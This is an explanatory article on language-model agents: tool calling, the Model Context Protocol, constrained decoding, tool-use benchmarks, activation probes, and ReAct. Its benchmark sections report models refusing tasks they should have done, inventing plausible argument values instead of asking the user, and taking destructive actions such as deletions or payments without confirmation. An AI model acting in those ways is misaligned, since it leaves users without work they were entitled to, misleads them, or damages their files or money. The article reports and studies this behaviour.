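# Tool use and large action spaces in language-model agents

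## What a language-model agent is and how it acts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Examples include coding assistants that edit and test software, and programs that browse the web or manage a calendar. An agent's tools are the named functions the program offers to the model, such as a web search or a calendar update. Its action space is the set of all actions available at a given moment. An action space may contain only a dozen commands, but when tools accept free text, it can contain too many possible actions to list. Much of the research on agents concerns how to choose well among these actions and how to limit the harm from bad choices.

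### From text to action

A language model takes in text, and in many current systems also images, and produces text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this formally. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and a program generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. This process can't open a calendar, so without tools, the most useful reply a model can give to "move my meeting" is directions for the user to follow. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that hosts open-source agent projects, describes such users as the model's hands. Granados adds that the model receives no information about the real calendar, so its directions rest on guesses about what is in it.

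An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds an input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram in a project's README file, and the model first calls the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the printed text to the input, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no tool call.

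The model only returns a description of a function call, and the developer's own code runs the function and passes back the result. The programmer Willison (2023) explained this on the day OpenAI began offering the arrangement to developers.

Writers use the word "agent" loosely. Bolin often means only the harness, while Sumers and colleagues mean the whole system, including the model. The second sense is more useful because neither the model nor the harness can carry out a task, such as rescheduling a meeting, without the other.

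The input grows with every step because the harness keeps appending to it. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, which can exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one query. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the long record with a shorter one.

### Notation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a paper on mixing written reasoning with actions, use a compact notation for this cycle. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which is whatever the environment returns, and takes an action $a_t$ from the action space $\mathcal{A}$. The context is the record so far:

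$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, is the rule that gives each action a probability in light of that record. In a language-model agent the model is the policy. Since an action is a string of tokens, its probability is a product, which Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, wrote out for a model that proposes commands in text games. For an action of $m$ tokens, with $a_t^i$ as the $i$-th token,

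$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(a_t^i \mid a_t^1, \ldots, a_t^{i-1}, c_t)$$

The environment also has a state, which is the full set of facts about it at a given moment. The agent never reads the state directly, but an observation reveals part of it.

The history $c_t$ includes everything that has happened, but the design of the harness determines how much of it the model reads, and many agents read only part. The text-game model of 2020 read only the latest two observations and the action between them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave its web-browsing model a fresh input at each step with a written summary of the current situation, so the model could not see anything the summary left out. Codex, by contrast, keeps the full record for as long as it fits.

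### A worked example: moving a meeting

Suppose an office assistant has two tools. The first, `search_calendar`, takes a start time, an end time and an optional search phrase, and returns the matching events in the user's calendar. The second, `update_event`, takes an event's identifier and a new start and end time, and moves the event to that time. On Monday 7 December 2026, the user asks the assistant to move the budget meeting with Priya from Thursday to Friday afternoon.

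| Step | What the model reads | What the model writes | What the harness does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $o_1$: standing instructions, today's date, descriptions of the two tools, the user's request | $a_1$: `search_calendar(start="2026-12-10 00:00", end="2026-12-10 23:59", text="budget")` | Recognises a tool call, checks the arguments, queries the calendar software | $o_2$: one event, "Budget review", 10:00 to 11:00, with Priya, identifier `evt_482` |
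| 2 | All of the above, with $a_1$ and $o_2$ added | $a_2$: `search_calendar(start="2026-12-11 12:00", end="2026-12-11 18:00")` | Queries the calendar again | $o_3$: two events, 12:30 to 14:00 and 15:30 to 16:30 |
| 3 | All of the above, with $a_2$ and $o_3$ added | $a_3$: `update_event(id="evt_482", start="2026-12-11 14:00", end="2026-12-11 15:00")` | Changes the event | $o_4$: confirmation, with the new times |
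| 4 | All of the above, with $a_3$ and $o_4$ added | $a_4$: a message that the budget review now runs from 14:00 to 15:00 on Friday | Finds no tool call, shows the message to the user and stops | Nothing, until the user writes again |

The task needs a loop because the update requires the identifier `evt_482`, which does not appear in the user's request. No model, however capable, could have written the correct update at step 1. The model could copy the identifier from $o_2$ only after the harness had fetched it.

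Only step 3 changes anything outside the conversation. If the model had written its closing message at step 1 without calling a tool, the user would have read that the meeting had moved, but the calendar would not have changed. The harness would not catch this error because it has no rules about meetings and only detects tool calls and runs them.

In the example, Priya's availability at 14:00 on Friday is part of the state, but the assistant never observed it because both searches covered only the user's own calendar. Under a better policy, the assistant would have asked the user whether Priya was free before step 3. With a tool for looking up other people's free hours, it could have checked for itself.

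### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an assistant to a calendar service requires code. If each pair had its own connection, ten assistants and ten calendar services would need a hundred. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that removes this duplication.

The official Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview describes an exchange between a server, which is a program that offers tools, and a client, which is a component inside the AI application. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the tool's arguments and their types. The application merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined list to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the application intercepts it and identifies the server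 that offers the tool. The client then sends that server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application adds to the context. A calendar company can thus write one server with `search_calendar` and `update_event`, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use both. The standard covers only the traffic between client and server, so each application can use the model and manage its context in its own way.

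Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. In December 2025, it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol. The current version, the fifth release, is dated 28 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). The maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits in their release post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). This figure is a better indication of how much software uses the standard than of how many people do.

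That release made the protocol stateless, meaning each request carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. If a job needs information from an earlier call, the server can return an explicit identifier for the model to pass back as an argument, much as it did with `evt_482`. The maintainers found that this worked better than keeping the information in a hidden session, because the model can read the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. In November 2026, they announced a schedule of two releases a year on the Model Context Protocol blog, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

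### What makes an action space large

The number of tools is the most visible reason that an agent's action space can be large. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, and a single server can offer several tools. No agent connects to all of them, but an office assistant with access to email, documents, customer records and a few internal systems can easily have hundreds of tools. The set can also change during a task, since a server may notify its clients that its tools have changed. Bolin points out that acting on such a notice during a long conversation takes a lot of extra computation, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only while the opening part of the input, including the tool descriptions, stays exactly the same.

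The size of an agent's action space depends more on the arguments its tools accept than on the number of tools. Every different set of arguments makes a different action, so even the assistant with two tools can take an enormous number of actions. Suppose `update_event` works on a calendar with 200 events, and a meeting can start at any quarter-hour of the coming year and last for one of eight standard lengths. That gives 200 × 35,040 × 8, or about 56 million possible calls, of which a handful would satisfy the user. Free-text arguments allow far more, since a search phrase of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{47}$ forms. The browsing model of Nakano and colleagues had only ten commands, but one of them could send any query to a search engine.

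Most of these possibilities are useless, and text games are an extreme case. The adventure game *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which makes $697^4$, well over 200 billion, possible four-word commands. The game cannot interpret most of them. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao and colleagues give the example "eat troll with egg", and call an action admissible if the game can parse it and it changes the game's state. This definition suits games better than office work, because a calendar search changes nothing in the calendar, yet the assistant needed two such searches to do its job.

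Each additional step multiplies the number of possible action sequences. If each of ten steps offers 20 sensible actions, there are $20^{10}$ possible sequences, about ten trillion, and it is often impossible to tell whether a sequence was good until it ends.

Older methods of choosing an action become impractical when $\mathcal{A}$ is very large. The reinforcement learner that Yao and colleagues used for their games scores every available action, then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum over all of $\mathcal{A}$, which becomes impossible to compute. A language model avoids this sum because, as the product formula implies, it makes $m$ successive choices from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and never has to compare all $V^m$ strings. This makes it feasible to produce an action but does not ensure that the action is a good one. A well-formed call can still name an event that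 does not exist or an hour that is already taken.

### A short history

In 2020 Yao, Rao and colleagues trained a language model on records of human play to propose commands in text games. In 2021 Nakano and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by operating a text-only web browser. In 2022 ReAct used only a few worked examples in a model's input to get it to alternate between written reasoning and actions. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial interface. Developers could now describe functions to models trained to reply with suitable arguments (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) followed in 2024, and agents that work on long tasks using many tools followed in 2025 and 2026.

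METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this last development through the length of the software tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete the longest tasks of any agent measured, succeeding about half the time on tasks of roughly five hours, according to a METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). By the end of the year, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

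## How a model writes a tool call

The harness describes a tool to the model by turning the tool's schema into text, which the model reads as tokens in its context, next to the user's request. UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, a guide to running the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives a typical test item from that benchmark. A user has a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function to work with, whose schema looks like this when slightly shortened:

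```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
  "description": "Calculates the probability of getting k successes in n trials.",
  "properties": {
    "n": {"description": "The number of trials.", "type": "integer"},
    "k": {"description": "The number of successes.", "type": "integer"},
    "p": {"description": "The probability of success.", "type": "float"}
  }
}
```

The matching call is:

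```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
```

The schema doesn't mention dice, so the model has to infer that a roll is a trial and a six is a success. It also has to convert "60%" to 0.6.

Many models are trained in function calling, and their developers' interfaces accept schemas in a separate field. For other models, the harness writes the schemas into the standing instructions. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares notations for schemas and calls, did this with a prompt containing an explanation of the format, the list of tools and a template call with placeholders.

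The model writes the call from left to right, and the call's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of these probabilities are close to 1, because brackets, quotation marks and argument names are easy to predict. The model is uncertain mainly about the start of the tool's name and the argument values. Suppose it gives the right name a probability of 0.98, the right `n` and `k` 0.97 each, the right `p` 0.9, and everything else 1. The correct call then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.83.

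When the model has finished, a parser in the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the text. If no available tool has that name, or the arguments do not fit the schema, the harness can return the error as an observation, and the model can try again.

### Several calls at once

A model can write more than one call in a single output. In an example from NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and New York, and the expected output is a list of two `get_weather` calls. Writing both calls together saves one query to the model, and the harness can run them at the same time. This works only if neither call needs the other's result. In the calendar example, the assistant could have searched Thursday and Friday together, but it could not have written the update until it had the event's identifier.

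Terms vary between papers. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, use "parallel" only for simultaneous calls to different tools. They would call the weather example "repeated", and they use "nested" for a chain in which one call needs another's result.

Models do worse when a task mixes parallel and sequential calls. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildToolBench, which has 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations modelled on the logs of real users. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best overall result on the multi-step tasks, completed 55% of those that needed only parallel calls but 25% of those that needed both kinds.

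### Constrained decoding

A model can write a call that the parser cannot read. Constrained decoding prevents this. Software first turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every valid call. Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. If $V_i$ is the set of allowed tokens at position $i$, the new probability of an allowed token $a^i$ is

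$$q(a^i \mid a^{<i}, c) = \frac{p(a^i \mid a^{<i}, c)}{\sum_{t \in V_i} p(t \mid a^{<i}, c)}$$

where $c$ is the context and $a^{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. At the start of the value of `n`, for example, digits stay available and letters do not. Working out $V_i$ is fiddly because the model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's units. One token may cover several units or only a fragment of one, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such software.

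The call always fits the grammar if the model has enough tokens to finish it. But masking tokens also changes which valid call the model writes, sometimes for the worse.

A support-ticket tool might have a `priority` argument that accepts "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". In this simplified example, the model writes one letter per token and has just read a report of a dangerous fault. It gives "l" a probability of 0.9 as the first letter. After "l", it would almost always write "life-threatening", which the tool does not accept, and would write "low" only 1% of the time. It gives the remaining 0.1 to "c", which always leads to "critical".

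Masking allows both letters because each begins an accepted value. The model therefore writes "l" 90% of the time. The mask then allows only "low", which gives the dangerous fault the lowest priority.

The sensible target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines this by requiring that any two valid outputs keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them. Here "low" had a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "critical" had 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so

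$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 0.08$$

Under true conditioning, the model writes "critical" about 92% of the time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking commits the model to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are errors.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Parser Already Knows* that masking can distort a model's probabilities even without odd wording. In their example, a grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model with no preference among them should produce 00000 with probability 1/17. Masking, which blocks only digits the grammar doesn't allow next, raises that to 1/2, because the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1 and a first digit of 0 leaves only one way to finish.

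An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. Computing that chance is impractical because it means summing over all possible continuations. Another option is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, but in the ticket example this would discard 89% of attempts. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the correction from the state of the parser. On logic formulas and database queries, this reduced the gap to the correct distribution by a factor of four to five compared with masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it, rewarding good whole outputs.

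The distortion is small for a model that rarely writes invalid calls. Masking and true conditioning both leave every valid call at least as probable as before, and differ only in how they redistribute the probability of invalid calls among the valid ones. If 2% of a model's calls would be invalid, the two methods can differ by at most two percentage points on any outcome. Masking distorts most for models that often write invalid calls, which are also the models that most need it. In the ticket example, the model's output was invalid 89% of the time.

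### Malformed calls and wrong calls

Suppose the model in the dice example ignored the 60% and used the probability for a fair die, about 0.167. The call would pass every check, because neither the grammar nor the harness can detect this error, and the function would return 13% instead of the correct 0.13%.

| Error | Example with the dice function | Can a check against the schemas catch it? |
|---|---|---|
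| Broken syntax | No closing bracket | Yes |
| Wrong type | `"n": "twenty"` | Yes |
| Missing required argument | No value for `p` | Yes |
| Invented tool | A call to `roll_dice`, which does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong tool | A call to a different function on the list | No |
| Wrong value | `"p": 0.167` | No |
| Unnecessary call | A call when the user only asked what "binomial" means | No |

When a request lacks a value that the tool requires, the model often fills in a wrong one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up a plausible value when they should have asked the user. Constrained decoding can't prevent this and may make it worse, because once the model has started the call, the grammar requires it to fill in the argument before finishing.

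Schema checks miss nearly all the errors that strong models still make. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, audited seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% of their failed calls broke the schema. Even perfect constrained decoding would not have prevented the rest. They trace the difficulty to values several layers deep in nested objects, values that the model must find in an earlier tool's long output, and arguments that depend on one another. In one cloud-networking tool, for example, `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Such rules usually appear only in the written descriptions, where a grammar can't enforce them. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in every field correctly in 33.4% of calls when given no examples.

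Some small open models still break the syntax. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models 750 single-call tests each. Gemma 3 1B wrote unparseable output in 52% of its tests, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 2%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so only once. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B each gave wrong values in about 5% of their calls.

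WildToolBench, from April 2026, breaks down the errors of larger models, mostly from 2025, by type. The table gives each type as a percentage of that model's own errors, so it doesn't show which model makes the fewest errors. It also omits a few categories, such as stopping early.

| Model | Refusal | Wrong tool or missing information | Redundant call | Wrong argument type | Invented argument | Wrong value |
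|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 24.6 | 8.0 | 23.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 7.8 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.4 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| o1 | 30.6 | 8.5 | 21.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 21.7 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| Grok 4 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
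| GLM-4.5 | 10.9 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 12.9 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 6.5 | 30.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 12.6 |

Wrong types account for at most 3.5% of any listed model's errors. The models differ more in how often they refuse to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 often refused tasks they should have done, while Grok 4 rarely refused and often called the wrong tool or acted without the information it needed.

The models did better on this benchmark than its headline result suggests. None of the 57 models got more than 15% of conversations right, but each conversation contains four tasks, and failing one makes the whole conversation count as wrong. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model, completed 61% of individual tasks, and $0.61^4$ is about 14%, close to its actual score of 14.5%.

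*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests newer models on escape-room puzzles in which an agent must use unfamiliar tools and pass the results of some to others. The table gives the average number of each type of error per puzzle, for puzzles with 20 linked tools and objects.

| Model | Missing required argument | Object used as a tool | Wrong format | Tool calls per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
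|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 101 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 151 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 214 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 127 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 131 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 138 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 120 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 152 | 18% |
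| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 147 | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 141 | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 151 | 5% |

GPT-5 is the only model that still makes format errors, and its successor, GPT-5.4, makes none. The three strongest models leave out a required argument in at most about one call in 200, compared with one in 11 for GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2. A model can avoid these errors and still do poorly. Gemini 3 Flash makes as few of them as Gemini 3.1 Pro but solves less than a third as many puzzles. Even Claude Opus 4.6 supplied values traceable to earlier results only 48% of the time when it used a tool that depended on those results.

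### Example calls in the tool definition

Some wrong values come from gaps in the schema. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a `create_ticket` tool whose `due_date` argument is a string. "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both valid strings, but the service behind the tool may accept only one. The schema also doesn't specify whether a user's identifier looks like "12345" or "USR-12345". It requires only the title and doesn't specify which tickets also need the reporter's contact details.

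Anthropic's remedy is to include a few sample calls in the tool's definition. The definition of `create_ticket` has three: a critical bug report with full contact details and a four-hour deadline; a feature request with only a title, labels and a reporter; and a small internal task with only a title. From these the model can learn how to format dates and identifiers, and to give more detail for urgent problems. In Anthropic's internal test, sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The company did not describe the tasks, so it is hard to know whether other tools would benefit as much. The samples take up tokens in every context that includes the tool, and Anthropic recommends one to five per tool.

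### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) designed *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* to score calls to thousands of functions without running them all. Their program parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form that separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares it with a reference. According to *APIGen* (2024), which used an early 2,000-case version of the benchmark, this comparison checks the function's name, required parameters and data types, among other things. A smaller part of that version ran the calls and checked that they worked. Neither method needs a second model to judge the output, so the same output always gets the same score.

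Version 4 of the benchmark gave less weight to single calls and added tests of web search, reading and writing a memory, and sensitivity to format changes. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate testing toolkit, the search and memory tasks count for 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations for 30%. Two groups of single-turn calls count for 10% each, as does recognising when no available function fits the request.

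Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and long sequences of decisions. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score close to the maximum on the older single-turn tests but fail the multi-turn ones.

For multi-turn conversations, the benchmark checks only the final state of a simulated service, not the calls that led there. Kovalenko (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, objects that a model can make extra calls without penalty. A model that asks before deleting something or making a payment fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. Kovalenko ran all 128 functions in the benchmark's simulators to see what each one changed, and four annotators decided which changes were destructive. In the basic multi-turn category, 322 of the 734 reference turns take a destructive action without confirmation. Of the 712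 conversations that require such an action, no model completed more than six with every destructive call confirmed. A model can therefore get a high multi-turn score while behaving in ways that many users would not want from an agent with access to their files or money.

### Reading a call from the model's activations

Since schema checks miss most of the errors that strong models make, researchers have looked for signs of errors inside the model. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a hidden state to predict something about the output, such as whether a call is wrong. Outside researchers can probe only open models, because probing requires access to the model's internals.

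Yeats and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of a finished call, when the harness could still stop the call. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random wrong call a higher score than a random correct one. Random guessing would get 0.5. For most of the models, the probes scored above 0.8 at most layers, and they did better on 70-billion-parameter models than on those with about 8 billion. Probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax also detected invented names, wrong types and unnecessary calls, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many of the models. This suggests that the hidden state carries a fairly general sign of error.

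False alarms limit the probes' practical value. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls made by the 70-billion-parameter models, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, such a probe raises 396 alarms, and 306 of them are false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second attempt, but a person who had to check each one would soon tire.

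A probe can also predict whether a value will be correct before the model writes it. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu and colleagues did this from the hidden state just before each value, with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for token probability. They also used the probe to choose the best of several sampled calls. The probe's accuracy declined when they changed the dataset, the model or the randomness of the sampling, so each new domain needs its own probe and labelled examples.

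A model's hidden states carry information about which tool it will call even before it starts writing the call. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each tool by averaging the hidden states at the end of two or three requests for it. To steer a model from tool A to tool B, they subtracted A's vector from B's and added a scaled copy of the difference to the hidden state for a new request. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of tool pairs. Without the change, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time. Some models also adapted the arguments to the new tool. When steered from translation to music, Gemma 3 4B turned a request to translate "hello" into a call for a song named "hello".

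The vectors might only have recorded what each request was about, since a separate program that saw only the request could predict the right tool about as well. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes what the model does. To check whether steering merely raised the score of the tool's name at the output, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that did so. In the middle layers, 92–100% of the switches remained, so at least part of the choice happens before the model starts to produce the name.

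The method never switched between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are almost parallel, and at the last layer it could not separate tools whose names begin with the same token. Requests about equally close to two tools' vectors were more likely to end in a wrong call, but this predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.61–0.78, based on 13 to 61 errors per model. In 20 airline customer-service tasks, replacing the model's own choices with those read from the vectors changed the success rate by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model.

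## Reasoning between actions: ReAct and its critics

A model can write out its reasoning about which tool call to make before making it. Yao and colleagues built an agent around this idea in *ReAct* (2022), and developers now train models to do it. Later studies disagree about how much the written reasoning helps.

### How ReAct works

ReAct enlarges the action space from $\mathcal{A}$ to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

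where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text at all. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

In the calendar example, the assistant could have written before step 3 that Friday is free from 14:00 to 15:30 but that it doesn't know whether Priya is free. Writing this would not have changed the calendar, but the model would have had the sentence in its context when it chose its next action.

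Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, learning to choose from $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ from scratch would be very hard. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which could already write sensible English. In their main experiments, they put a few handwritten trajectories in its input for it to imitate, without training it further.

One of the tests in the ReAct paper was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent had three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, and `finish[answer]` ends the task. In one handwritten trajectory, paraphrased here, the agent finds out whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after.

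| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I only need to find out whom Milhouse is named after | `search[Milhouse]` | Milhouse is a recurring character in *The Simpsons* |
| 2 | This passage doesn't explain the name, so I could look for "named after" | `lookup[named after]` | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | So the answer is Richard Nixon | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | None |

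In the second thought, the agent notes that the search did not answer the question and works out what to try next. The agent wrote a thought before every action in question answering, but in longer tasks with many routine actions, it decided when to write one.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with two reduced versions of the same prompts. "Acting alone" removed the thoughts, and "reasoning alone" removed the actions and observations, so the model relied on what it had learned in training. They also tested ReAct on Fever, a benchmark in which the agent checks a claim against Wikipedia.

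| Method | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if ReAct runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

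Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each test. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory, and only the combined methods beat the majority vote. Systems trained specifically for these tests scored much higher, reaching 67.5% and 89.5%.

To see why ReAct and reasoning alone failed, the ReAct team labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. ReAct's reasoning errors included loops in which the agent repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. The two methods failed about equally often overall, so access to Wikipedia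 mostly replaced one kind of error with others.

ReAct's advantage was larger in tasks that required many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for acting alone and 37% for an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type. ReAct's average over the six prompts was 57%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% for acting alone and 60% for human experts. Without thoughts, the ALFWorld agent often failed to divide the goal into steps or lost track of what had happened. The agent succeeded in one game it had previously failed after a person deleted an invented sentence from one of its thoughts and added hints to another.

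The team also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct HotpotQA answers. ReAct went from the worst of the four basic methods on these models to the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods.

### What the critics changed

ReAct's gain on ALFWorld could come from the content of the thoughts, their position between the actions, or the worked examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested these explanations by editing the two examples in the prompt. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a comparison with acting without thoughts.

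One variant put all the reasoning at the start of each example. Another replaced the thoughts with an empty phrase, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. A third inserted failed actions into the examples. Of the last two, one used synonyms for objects and places ("cupboard" for "cabinet"), and the other showed a different type of task from the one the agent had to do. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed.

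| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | Reasoning first | Empty phrase | Failed actions | Synonyms | Other task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0314 | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
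| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

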